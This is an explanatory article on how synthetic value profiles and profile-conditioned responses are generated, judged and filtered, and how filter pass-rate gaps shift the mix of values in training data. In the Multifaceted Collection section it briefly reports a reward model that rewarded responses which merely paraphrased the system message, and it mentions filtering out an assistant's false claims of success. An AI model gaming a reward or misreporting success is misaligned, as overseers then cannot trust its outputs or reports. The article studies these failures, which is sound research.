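# Filtering and validating synthetic value profiles and the responses written for them

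## What is generated, what is checked and what reaches training

Some language models adapt their answers to values that a user has stated. Training this ability takes many examples in which the same question gets different answers for people who want different things. Ordinary text contains few such examples, so developers generate them. One language model describes what an imagined person cares about, and the same model or another one writes an answer meant to suit that person. This method can easily produce hundreds of thousands of examples, but some are faulty. They may describe people who could not exist or who are very unlikely, repeat the same person in slightly different words, or give answers that would have suited anybody. Developers can screen the data for these faults before training, often with a language model, but every screen makes mistakes. If it wrongly removes examples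 of some values more often than others, the model will be trained on fewer examples of those values than its developers intended.

A *value profile* is a natural-language description of what a person values or prefers, given to a model as guidance. It is often part of the *system message*, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. A *profile-conditioned response* is an answer that a model generates with the profile in its prompt and that should fit the profile.

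Suppose a profile describes someone who puts family obligations ahead of savings, takes their Catholic faith seriously but dislikes sermons, and wants short, blunt answers. The system message might read: "You advise a practising Catholic for whom family comes before money. Be brief and direct, and don't preach." The user asks whether to lend a brother $8,000 to keep his café open. A fitting response could be: "Lend it if you can live without it. Write down when he'll pay you back, so it doesn't cause trouble between you." Without the system message, the same question would probably get a balanced, page-long answer about the risks of lending to relatives.

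*Adherence* is the degree to which a response reflects its profile. The café answer is short, and its advice starts from the brother rather than the bank balance. Its only reference to Catholicism is a brief mention of Christmas, and readers could disagree about whether it should say more. Checking adherence means settling such disagreements many thousands of times.

### The steps in order

Most pipelines follow roughly the same sequence, starting with the profiles. Developers usually seed each prompt with something different, such as an age, an occupation, a set of personality scores or a passage of real text. If they just asked a model for ten thousand people, it would return variations on a handful, as NVIDIA notes in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, its account of how it builds synthetic people for training data.

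The profiles then go through a first round of filtering. A *filter* is any rule or model that determines which generated items stay in the training set. This round checks for *contradictions*, attributes that cannot all be true of one person. The café profile mentions a brother, for example, so it would contradict itself if it also described an only child. The round also checks for *near-duplicates*, items so similar to one already in the set, by some chosen measure, that they add little. A profile reading "Catholic, family before finances, hates long answers" would probably count as a near-duplicate of the one above. Some pipelines also estimate *plausibility*, or how likely a profile is to describe a real person.

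A model then writes a response for each pair of system message and request, and an *LLM judge* usually checks whether the response fits. The judge is a language model prompted to score or compare items against stated criteria. The criteria and the meaning of each score make up the *rubric*. Under a rubric for the café question, an answer might score 5 if its advice and manner both follow the profile, 3 if it is suitably blunt but gives generic advice, and 1 if it tells the user to put savings first. A *reward model* can do similar work without a written rubric. Developers train it, typically on pairs of better and worse responses, to output a single number for how good a response is.

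To filter items by score, the developer needs a *threshold*, the minimum score an item must reach to be kept. *FineInstructions* (2026), which turns web documents into questions and answers, uses a small judge to score the pairs on a five-point rubric and keeps those that score 4 or more.

The examples that survive filtering are used for *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on a much smaller, more specific set of examples. Fine-tuning makes each stored response a little more probable after its system message and request, even when the response does not fit them.

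Filtering can discard most of what a pipeline generates. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA software in which rule-based validators and LLM judges attach pass marks or scores to each record. Rejected records remain available for diagnosis, along with the checks they failed. One pipeline for database queries generated 300,000 candidates and kept 96,500. Database queries are easy to filter because software can check their syntax, but no comparable test exists for whether an answer suits a devout person with a struggling brother.

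### The Multifaceted Collection

The Multifaceted Collection, an early and well-documented value-profile dataset, involved little filtering. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*. They wanted a model that could follow a new user's preferences from the system message alone, without retraining for each person. They had noticed that openly available models did this poorly, and suspected the cause was training on a single generic message such as "You are a helpful assistant". So they built the dataset with almost 200,000 different system messages and used it to train Janus, a seven-billion-parameter model.

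The researchers took 65,653 instructions (user requests) from five existing datasets and wrote 107 descriptions of values by hand under four headings: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For each instruction, GPT-4-Turbo received one handwritten set of values as an example and generated three new sets, each covering all four headings. It then turned each new set into a system message and wrote a response to match. In one example, the user requests a Python function that reports which of two strings is longer. The system message instructs the model to give code straight away, show several ways to solve the problem, assume the reader has basic programming knowledge, and pay attention to the ethics of code.

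As that example suggests, "value" has a broad meaning here. The handwritten list includes morality, cultural inclusiveness and admitting mistakes, but much of it concerns how someone likes things explained. A dataset like this can teach a model to follow a system message, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will handle people whose moral or religious commitments conflict.

Lee and colleagues filtered only the instructions. They started with 1.27 million, removed exact duplicates, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. Many of these already told the model what role to play or whom to address, and the team worried that this would skew every generated profile in one direction. They therefore removed any instruction that matched a short text pattern built around phrases such as "you are", "imagine" and "take a role". This left 65,653 instructions, so the step appears to have removed about a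 third of the sample. Such a simple pattern also removes requests that do neither, such as a geometry problem that asks the reader to imagine a cube.

All of this happened before GPT-4-Turbo wrote any profiles, and the data hardly shrank afterwards. Three system messages for each of 65,653 instructions makes 196,959, and the finished collection contains 196,956 unique ones.

Lee and colleagues used ROUGE-L to measure how much the three generated profiles for each instruction differed. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and converts its length into a score from 0 to 1. They compared the profiles pair by pair under each of the four headings, making twelve comparisons per instruction, and the average score was about 0.21. That is low, and it supports their claim that the three profiles do not simply repeat one another. But they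 compared profiles only within the same instruction, so the same profile could appear under thousands of different instructions without changing the average.

LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, judged the quality of 20,000 randomly chosen system messages, each shown with its instruction. The average score for relevance and specificity was 3.74 out of 5, with 68.8% scoring 4 or higher. For coherence and naturalness, the average was 4.01, with 85.6% scoring 4 or higher. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, checked the system messages, instructions and responses, and rated 99.2% of the items safe.

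These figures are decent, but none of them measures whether the responses follow the profile. The judge scored system messages against instructions and never received the responses. The safety classifier checked the responses only for unsafe content. None of these measurements would have detected a response that answered the request well but ignored the profile.

### What human readers found

The closest thing to an adherence check is a human review of Multifaceted Bench, a test set the team built to evaluate Janus in much the same way as they built the training data. It has 315 instructions with three system messages each, and each of the resulting 945 items has a reference answer from GPT-4-Turbo and a set of scoring rubrics. Nine annotators, all Korean undergraduates with good English, judged 70% of the reference answers to be good. Another 23.7% answered the user's request but did not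 follow the system message, and 6.3% were poor. The annotators also found that 22.8% of the rubrics did not properly address the item's system message.

Almost a quarter of the answers had the fault that an adherence filter exists to catch, even though they came from one of the strongest models of the time and the system message was in its prompt. The same model produced the training responses by a similar route. As a rough extrapolation, if the same rate held, about 47,000 of them would answer the request but not follow the profile. The annotators split the instructions between them, 35 each, so only one person judged each item, and a stricter or more lenient group could have produced quite different figures.

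Lee and colleagues removed 24 of the 945 items, or 2.5%. By the annotators' percentages, about 60 reference answers were poor and about 224 others didn't follow the system message, so most of the answers with a known fault stayed in the test set. The judge that graded models on the benchmark received the reference answer alongside the rubric, so a model that followed the system message closely could lose marks for departing from a reference answer that didn't.

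Janus still performed well in human comparisons on the benchmark, winning or tying 75.2% of the time against Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% against GPT-4, a far larger model. Fine-tuning evidently tolerates a good deal of noise, at least on average. But an average win rate can't show whether the ill-fitting responses clustered around particular kinds of profile. If they did, the model would have learned to neglect those profiles.

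The noise enters reward models more directly. To train one, Lee and colleagues paired the response written for a given system message, which they labelled preferred, with a response to the same instruction under a different system message, which they labelled rejected. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where r is the model's score, x is the input, y_c and y_r are the preferred and rejected responses, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Because the labels depend on which system message each response was written for, a response that ignores its own system message still counts as preferred. When the team used the reward model for reinforcement learning, it also rewarded responses that simply paraphrased the system message, until they trained it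 further on general helpfulness data.

### Measuring and filtering

The figure "68.8% scored 4 or higher" describes an unfiltered dataset. Scoring the sample measured its quality but removed nothing from the data the model learns from. If the team had scored the whole collection and required at least 4 for relevance, it would have removed about 61,000 system messages, judging by the sample.

Filtering by the judge's scores might have improved the training set, but evidence that a judge is good enough to report an average does not show that it is good enough to filter with. A mistake in a score used only for measurement makes a reported figure slightly wrong, while a mistake in a score used for filtering removes a good example from the training data or leaves a bad one in. For example, if a small judge marked down unusual system messages along with irrelevant ones, filtering with it would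 make the dataset more conventional.

### Personas in 2026 pipelines

Developers now generate synthetic people on a much larger scale. Nemotron-Personas, NVIDIA's public collection, held about 53 million personas for seven countries when NVIDIA described its method. It has since grown to ten regional datasets. For each persona, the pipeline samples scores on the Big Five personality traits and turns them into short descriptions. It then draws age, education, occupation, marital status and location from a statistical model fitted to census and similar data. A language model expands these details into a cultural background, skills, goals and hobbies, and a second model call writes the persona descriptions.

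The main safeguard against impossible people is to sample their attributes together, using the correlations found in real populations, before generating any text. NVIDIA points out that sampling each attribute separately could produce a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. Sampling them together makes such records rare. The pipeline also prompts the language model to keep the parts it writes internally consistent. A schema check confirms that each field in those parts has the right format, but it cannot detect whether the fields contradict each other.

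NVIDIA uses these personas to train its own models, often for the user's side of the conversation. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on one of these models, describes a simulated user who receives a persona and a set of software tools, invents a task that such a person might have, and brings it to a simulated assistant. Judges score each turn and the whole conversation, and rules are used to verify the tool calls. This process produced 1.5 million conversations. The personas add variety to the requests, and the checks are meant to ensure that the assistant uses its tools correctly.

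Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Muse Glimmer team, 2026) describes training data for an assistant that runs on consumer hardware, with a more detailed life built around each persona. The pipeline samples an age, a region and Big Five scores, and a model expands these into a person with a job, habits, dreams and worries. For other personas, the model starts from a passage of real text and infers who might plausibly have written it. Each person then gets 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of emails, messages and calendar entries, and the assistant performs tasks in that setting. The team filters the results heavily, removing conversations in which the assistant failed at the task, duplicates, incoherent text, and moments that reveal the setting is simulated. A judge then screens out invented facts and false claims of success. These filters test whether the assistant completed the task honestly, but the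 team lists no criterion for whether it did so in a way this particular person would have wanted.

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) does filter the profiles themselves. A judge model that had written none of the personas scored each one for coherence, plausibility, stereotyping and realism, and the team kept about 95% of them. That left 743,010 personas with detailed typing habits, which the team used to rewrite the user's side of existing conversations. A model with the persona in its system prompt wrote the assistant's replies, but the team left that prompt out of the saved conversations. A model trained on this data therefore has to infer preferences from how the user writes, whereas Janus learned from examples that state them outright. Someone who later inspects a single conversation also has no profile to compare the reply with.

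A final judge then checked the conversations for six faults, including the wrong language, cut-off text and failure to address the request. This reduced 1,606,837 conversations to 1,237,976. Failure to take on the persona was not one of the six faults. Doan and colleagues measured that separately, and their judge found that 67.1% of the rewrites in the released corpus had adopted the persona's style; the rest were kept anyway. The final check passed 89.2% of the conversations with replies from Google's Gemma and 68.0% of those with replies from Mistral's Ministral, which by itself raises Gemma's share of the text that reaches training.

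## How a filter changes the mix of values

PersonaFactory's final check passed conversations with Gemma's replies more often than those with Ministral's. If each model had written half of the replies, Gemma's would have made up about 57% of those that remained after the check. A filter changes the mix of values in the same way if it passes responses expressing some values more often than others.

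Let p(v) be the share of the pool that expresses value v before filtering. Let a(v) be the *pass rate* for v, the fraction of those items that the filter keeps. The share of v after filtering is:

p′(v) = p(v)a(v) / Σ p(u)a(u)

The sum runs over every value u in the pool and equals the filter's average pass rate. A value gains share if its pass rate is above that average and loses share if it is below. Real profiles combine several values, so v may stand for a combination, or simply for whether a profile mentions religious duty.

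With only two values, A and B, odds (B's share divided by A's) are easier to work with. Filtering multiplies these odds by a(B)/a(A), the *pass-rate ratio*, and nothing else about the filter affects the mix. A filter that keeps only 10% of each value leaves the mix unchanged. One that keeps 98% of A and 80% of B cuts B's odds by almost a fifth, even though it keeps most of both.

### Where the gap comes from

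When a judge checks responses against profiles, the pass rate has three parts:

a(v) = g(v)t(v) + (1 − g(v))f(v)

Here g(v) is the fraction of responses for v that reflect their profile, t(v) is the fraction of these good responses that the judge accepts, and f(v) is the fraction of bad responses that it accepts. If the pipeline also checks the profiles beforehand, that check's pass rate multiplies the whole expression.

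Suppose 80% of the profiles in a pool put personal choice first (value A) and 20% put duty to family first (value B). The rates below are invented, but none is extreme.

| | Value A | Value B |
|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering | 80% | 20% |
| Profiles that pass a plausibility check | 98% | 85% |
| Responses that truly reflect the profile | 90% | 80% |
| Good responses the judge accepts | 95% | 85% |
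| Bad responses the judge accepts | 20% | 20% |
| Overall pass rate | 85.8% | 61.2% |
| Share after filtering | 84.9% | 15.1% |

For A, the overall pass rate is 0.98 × (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20), or about 0.858. For B, it is 0.85 × (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.20), or 0.612. The pass-rate ratio is about 0.71, and B's share falls by almost a quarter. The judge is still correct on about 92% of the responses that reach it. A developer who tested it on a random sample would probably be pleased with that figure, but it mostly reflects the judge's accuracy on A, which would supply four-fifths of the sample.

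Part of the drop in B's share is justified, because the generator wrote worse responses for B and the filter is meant to remove bad responses. But if the plausibility check had passed the same share of profiles for both values and the judge had accepted 95% of good responses for both, B's share would have fallen only to 18.6%. The rest of the drop comes from the judge rejecting good responses for B and from the plausibility check rejecting more of B's profiles, which it may or may not have had good reason to do. Among the responses that pass the filter, 5.6% of B's do not reflect their profile, compared with 2.3% of A's.

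A developer who knows only that B passes 61% of the time cannot tell whether the failures come from the generator or the judge. To find out, the developer needs people to label a sample of responses, including rejected ones. Both causes are plausible, since generators can struggle with incongruous profiles and judges can favour some values over others.

### Why a stricter threshold widens the gap

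Suppose the judge's scores for A follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for B follow the same distribution except that the mean is 0.3 lower. This difference is small enough that a randomly chosen response for B would still outscore a randomly chosen response for A about 42% of the time.

| Threshold | A kept | B kept | Pass-rate ratio | B's share, starting from 20% |
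|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 0.90 | 18.4% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.76 | 16.0% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.7% | 0.61 | 13.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.47 | 10.5% |

The ratio of B's pass rate to A's falls because B becomes scarcer relative to A as scores rise. At a score of s, the density of B relative to A is exp(−0.3s − 0.045), which is 0.96 at a score of 0, 0.71 at 1 and 0.52 at 2. Raising the threshold therefore removes items that contain relatively more of B than the items that stay. The difference between the pass rates also shrinks, from 11.8 percentage points at a threshold of 0 to 1.2 at a threshold of 2, so someone who tracked only the difference would conclude that the stricter filter was fairer.

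For this to happen, B's density relative to A's has to keep falling as the score rises, but the scores don't have to be normal. Unequal spreads can violate that condition. If B's mean is still 0.3 lower but its standard deviation is 1.3, the pass-rate ratio is 0.82 at a threshold of 0, 1 at a threshold of 1, and 1.69 at a threshold of 2, so a threshold above 1 would increase B's share. This could happen if a judge gave B's responses very high and very low scores more often than A's.

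Saturated scores also limit how much a filter can change the mix of values. If 70% of A's responses and 65% of B's receive the top mark on a five-point rubric, then requiring a 5 keeps B's responses at 0.93 times the rate of A's, and no stricter threshold is available. To predict what a new threshold will do, a developer therefore needs the full distribution of scores for each value, not just the average.

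### What audits of web data found

Researchers first measured these effects in the filters that select web pages and images for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large, general dataset.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a simple classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web text. Their version did so with 91.7% accuracy. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. In a regression on 968 of the schools, scores were higher in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas. With the other factors held constant, articles from an entirely rural county would score about 7 percentage points lower than articles from an entirely urban one.

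The classifier had no information about where a school was, so its scores must have depended on differences in the writing. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and using the first or second person lowered the score by about 5 points. Factually unreliable news sites scored about the same as reliable ones. But most demographic effects were modest, and together they explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The study measured scores, not pass rates, so it does not show how much the filter changed the mix of text in GPT-3's training data.

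In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring that. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the creators' interests, occupations and locations from those pages, and ran ten filters on other text from the same sites. For most of the filters they simulated two policies, one that removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and one that kept only the highest-scoring 10%.

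A filter that keeps 10% of the data can change the mix much more than one that keeps 90%. At 90%, no group's share can grow by more than about 11%, because even a group that passes in full has only 1.11 times the average pass rate. At 10%, a group's share can grow up to tenfold. One classifier, trained to prefer pages that Reddit users had linked to, kept 32% of news and media pages at the 10% setting, which would roughly triple their share.

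A filter can change the mix of values even when it has no apparent connection to them. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the 10% of pages that a language detector rated most confidently as English, they kept 32% of the pages by self-described Christians. Another language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of those pages contained other languages, but the detectors also misclassified English text containing foreign names as non-English.

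The filters favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. This result is a good reason to measure pass rates instead of guessing which groups will lose out. The study tested each filter separately, but real pipelines apply several in a row. If one filter's pass rates don't depend on what the others removed, the ratios between groups' pass rates multiply, so several small gaps can produce a large one.

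In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues audited a filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for dataset design. The filter uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption matches an image, and keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs. In a subsample of about 11,000 images with a single detected face, face-analysis software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The female share fell from about 41% to 38%. The pass rate for images labelled female was only 3.8 percentage points lower than for those labelled male, but because so few images passed, it was about 0.87 times the male rate.

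Hong and colleagues use the term *exclusion amplification* for this pattern, in which an already underrepresented group also has a lower pass rate. The pattern was stronger for language. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample and had a pass rate of 48%, so by the reweighting formula they would make up about 57% of the filtered data. Captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities also passed less often than those that mentioned other identities. But the pattern did not always hold, as images that the team's method grouped as Black passed more often than those it grouped as White, although there were far fewer of them. The team guessed all these groups from faces, keywords and web addresses, and the guesses can be wrong more often for some groups than for others.

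*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters that remove offensive text. One filter, a list of banned sexual terms, flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These rates cannot be used in the formula as pass rates for ordinary web text, because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Two annotators, both linguistics students, reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the rate of wrong rejections could be lower in ordinary use.

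### What carries over to synthetic profiles

The same arithmetic applies to synthetic profiles, but the sizes of the gaps do not carry over, because they depend on the filter. Lucy and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.38) between the topic preferences of two filters that both used Wikipedia as their model of good writing. There is even less reason to expect a judge of personal advice to share the preferences of a caption matcher.

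A developer of synthetic data has some advantages over the web auditors. If the pipeline saves the profile with each response, the developer can read the values from it instead of inferring them from a face or a postcode. The developer also chose the original mix, so they can compare the filtered mix with it and generate more examples of whatever the filter removed too often.

The problem is harder in other ways. A web filter judges each page by itself, while an adherence check compares a response with a profile, which gives the judge another way to treat values differently. It is also harder to define a wrongful removal, because a deleted web page was usually somebody's real writing, while a deleted synthetic profile may be a caricature that no holder of the value would recognise, in which case the dataset is better without it. A pass-rate ratio of 0.7 is therefore a reason to read the rejected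 items, but does not by itself show that the filter is unfair.

Developers can also miss a loss when they use the same model to filter training data and to evaluate the result. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes this problem with a widely used toxicity scorer. Researchers used its scores to remove text from training data and then to grade the resulting models, so the evaluation counted the filter's mistakes as correct.

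### When a model trains on its own filtered output

Developers often use one generation of a model to write training data for the next. If the new model reproduces the mix it was trained on, and the same filter screens its output, the pass-rate ratio applies again. In the example above, B's odds start at 0.25 and are multiplied by 0.71 each round. Over three rounds, its share falls from 20% to 15.1%, then 11.3%, then 8.3%.

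Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a process ends. In their setup, a model generates K candidates and a rater picks one, with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is the reward, a number for how much the rater likes candidate x. The next model trains on the picks. When K is very large, the update becomes:

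p_new(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

where E[exp(r)] is the average of exp(r) over the current model's outputs. This is the reweighting formula again, with exp(r(x)) in place of the pass rate.

The average of exp(r), where r is the reward, provably rises every round until it reaches its maximum, and the variance of exp(r) shrinks to zero. In the limit, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as at the start. If the rater slightly prefers every response for value A to every response for value B, B eventually disappears.

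The proof relies on strong assumptions. The reward must have an upper limit and stay the same, and the first model must already produce some outputs with the top reward. Each new model must learn its training distribution perfectly and train only on curated output from the previous model.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the result in an experiment with small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept the 2,500 that a classifier recognised most confidently. The rule was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew steadily more unequal. When they mixed in real images, the shares stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose.

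Ferbach and colleagues also showed that the model stays within a fixed distance of a reference distribution, such as real data, if curated output makes up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates per pick. With two candidates, the limit is half. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allowed for raters who disagree and choose inconsistently. It found that below the same limit the process settles on a single outcome. Without any reference data it still settles, but a small change in the reward can produce a very different result.

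A filter that only accepts or rejects is closer to what most profile pipelines use. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed such a filter for linear regression. Filtering helped at first because it removed noise, but repeated rounds pulled the model towards the centre of the range the filter accepted, so the model took on any bias in the filter. Making the filter stricter or more lenient changed how fast this happened but not where the model ended up. If language models behave similarly, a more lenient threshold would delay a biased judge's effect without preventing it.

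Using several judges with different preferences might keep the mix of values from collapsing. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied a process that picks between two reward functions at random each time. They proved that if the two favour clearly different outputs, both kinds survive, in proportions close to how often the process uses each reward. In their image experiment, though, the less-used preference almost disappeared with a 30:70 split. The entropy of the classes, a measure of their variety, was 1.10 with an even split but 0.036 with the 30:70 split, about the same as with a single preference. Two classes in a 30:70 ratio would have had an entropy of 0.61.

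Preferences may also change over time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who gradually come to like what the system shows them. In this model, an output with a large enough early lead displaces all others. A large enough share of fixed reference data again prevents this.

All of this theory concerns selection, and retraining by itself seems to do much less. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism and repeatedly trained new copies on the previous copy's unfiltered output. The traits mostly stayed constant or faded. With free-form documents as training data, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Traits grew reliably only when the team kept training the same model to prefer its own recent outputs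 over the original model's. These experiments had no filter like the one in the three-round example, so they do not test its prediction, but they suggest that any steady drift would come mainly from the selection.

The loss would also compound less simply in many profile pipelines. If a developer draws new profiles from the same outside source each time, as NVIDIA does with census data, the mix returns to its starting point before every round of filtering. B would then end each round at 15.1% instead of falling to 8.3%. Its share could still fall more slowly, because a model trained on fewer responses for B may write worse ones next time, and the judge would then have good reason to reject more of them.

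## Impossible, unlikely and conflicted profiles

In the worked example, a plausibility check passed 98% of the profiles that put personal choice first and 85% of those that put family duty first. This gap is a fault if the rejected profiles described real but unfamiliar kinds of people, since the developer wanted that variety, but not if they described people who could not exist. Asking "Is this person realistic?" does not separate these cases, because a profile can look unrealistic for several unrelated reasons.

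### Four reasons a profile can look wrong

The *contradictions* that filters look for are seldom strictly logical ones. Child development and employment law rule out a five-year-old accountant, not the meaning of the words. Checking for contradictions therefore requires knowledge of the world, which can be local. The minimum age for marriage differs between countries, so a rule written for one country would wrongly reject some married teenagers in another.

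*Rarity* means only that few people have a given combination of attributes. Rarity is a poor reason to delete a profile, because every detailed profile is rare. Twenty independent attributes with five equally common values each give about 95 trillion combinations, so nearly all of them describe nobody alive, and even a profile that matches a living person is rare.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) defines an *incongruous* persona as one in which a trait makes the person's other traits less likely in human survey data, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. For two traits a and b, this means P(b | a) is lower than P(b).

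An incongruous profile can be fairly common. Suppose that 40% of a population wants to spend more on the military, but only 20% of liberals do. If 30% of the population is liberal, then liberals who want more military spending make up 6% of the population, or about one person in 17. Left-handed beekeepers are far rarer, but they are not incongruous unless left-handed people are less likely than others to keep bees.

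Finally, values that one person really holds can be in *tension*, because they sometimes require different actions. Someone may want both to be honest and to spare people's feelings. This combination is neither impossible nor unusual, and survey frequencies would not reveal it as a problem.

These distinctions matter most for profiles near the boundaries:

| Profile | What a careless check might object to | What it is |
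|---|---|---|
| A nun in a closed convent who has no phone and follows no news | Nobody lives like that now | Rare, but possible |
| A liberal who wants to spend more on the military | Liberals oppose military spending | Incongruous, but possible |
| A man who prizes honesty and hides from his devout parents that he has lost his faith | Honest people do not hide things | Two values in tension |
| A man who has never deceived anyone and has spent years pretending to his parents that he still believes | He has deceived his parents | A contradiction |

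The last two men in the table behave the same way, but one's profile gives a value and the other's gives a fact about his conduct. People often fail to live up to their values, so only the second profile is impossible.

The profile of the man who prizes honesty is also particularly useful for training. If he asks whether to take communion at his sister's wedding, a fitting response has to weigh his honesty against the hurt to his parents. If a check deleted every such profile, no one in the dataset would have conflicting values, and a model trained on it would get no practice at weighing one value against another.

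### How MatrAIx separates unlikely from impossible

One way to avoid confusing rare profiles with contradictory ones is to handle them in different parts of the pipeline. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *MatrAIx* when they built 8.3 billion persona records for simulated users who try out software and answer surveys. About two million records come from biographies, product reviews, surveys and similar sources. The rest are synthetic, and each has values for 1,290 attributes, including age, religiosity, political leaning and hobbies.

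The synthetic records are generated from a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one attribute to another means that the second depends on the first. For example, education depends on age. The arrows never form a loop, so the program can sample a value for each attribute after those it depends on. Li and colleagues added an arrow where a data source reported one attribute broken down by another. A language model then suggested pairs they might have missed, and people accepted or rejected each suggestion. The graph also contains 18 hidden factors, such as financial security, which make related attributes vary together but do not appear in the finished record.

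When the program reaches an attribute, it gives each possible value v a probability proportional to

π(v) × r(v) × m(v)

Here π(v) is the value's share of the whole population. The adjustment r(v) raises or lowers that share based on the attributes already drawn. The mask m(v) is 0 if a rule forbids the value and 1 otherwise.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the English proficiency of a persona who lives in North America and speaks English as their primary language. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

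| English proficiency | Whole population | Given primary language | Given region | Adjustment r | Mask m | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 10% | 0.022 | 0 | 0% |
| Basic | 30% | 8% | 20% | 0.178 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Fluent | 25% | 30% | 35% | 1.680 | 1 | 22.4% |
| Native | 15% | 60% | 35% | 9.333 | 1 | 74.7% |

To get the adjustment for "Native", the program divides the share given the language by the population share (0.60/0.15 = 4), does the same for the share given the region (0.35/0.15 ≈ 2.33), and multiplies the results to get 9.33. It then multiplies this adjustment by the population share of 0.15 to get 1.40. The corresponding products for all allowed values add up to 1.873, so the final probability of "Native" is 1.40/1.873, or 74.7%.

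"Basic" is unlikely in this setting but keeps a probability of 2.8%, so a million such personas would include about 28,000 people with only basic English. The mask removes "None" completely, but the adjustment had already reduced its probability to about 0.35%. The mask therefore changes the overall mix very little, while guaranteeing that a forbidden combination never appears. Because the mask does not depend on how common a combination is, it does not further lower the probability of unusual but allowed personas.

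The adjustments can still make a population too typical. In the example, the final probability of "Native" is higher than either source alone gives, and the probability of "Basic" is lower. Multiplying the two ratios is correct if language and region provide separate evidence. But people in North America are often native English speakers partly because English is their primary language, so multiplying may count some of the same evidence twice. The full formula has an exponent for each source that can weaken that source's effect, but in the example both exponents are 1, which leaves the effects unchanged.

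Li and colleagues describe the rules behind the mask as "asserted rather than estimated", so no data source corrects a wrong rule. Even the rule about English depends on how primary language is defined. A household survey could reasonably list English as the primary language of a child who cannot speak yet.

After sampling, the team also checked the finished records against 21 hard rules. These rejected 239,310 of 10,002,288,277 records, or about one in 42,000. Deduplication later removed roughly a thousand times as many. A missing field in a record drawn from a real person never counted as a conflict. The software saved each rejection as a mark on the record, along with counts for each rule, so a developer can see what each rule removed.

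This very low rate does not show that the remaining records are coherent. The mask had already prevented many contradictions during sampling, and 21 rules can cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly 831,000 possible pairs of the 1,290 attributes. A record can still pass with two contradictory attributes if no arrow or rule connects them.

### Why another team rejected 43%

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, rejected profiles about 18,000 times as often, although they wanted to keep unusual people. They were studying whether language models playing many different personas produce a varied population. To make the test hard, they sampled combinations of 26 attributes, including age, occupation, religion, politics, criminal record and the Big Five personality traits. Annotators independently screened each of the 2,000 profiles and settled disagreements by discussion,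 excluding 856 and keeping 1,144.

The exclusions included young children with a spouse, people too young for their occupation or education, and people whose age did not fit their veteran status. The annotators deliberately kept combinations that went against stereotypes, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant.

The two rejection rates measure different things. MatrAIx's is the rate of contradictions that remained after a sampler had already avoided many of them, whereas the 43% comes from a pool of attribute combinations for which Xiao and colleagues describe no comparable safeguard. Their 856 exclusions also include incomplete profiles, which they do not count separately and which MatrAIx's rules would have let through. Finally, human readers can object to combinations that a program's written rules do not cover.

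When profiles have many attributes, the rejection rate can also be high even if few pairs of attributes clash. Each profile has 26 attributes, which form 325 pairs. If all 856 rejected profiles had been contradictory and every pair had been equally likely to clash, independently of the others, a clash rate of just 0.17% per pair would have been enough. Removing 43% of the pool is therefore compatible with a fairly tolerant screen. Some decisions may still have been overcautious, since the annotators' criterion, "cannot plausibly co-occur", covers more than strict impossibility.

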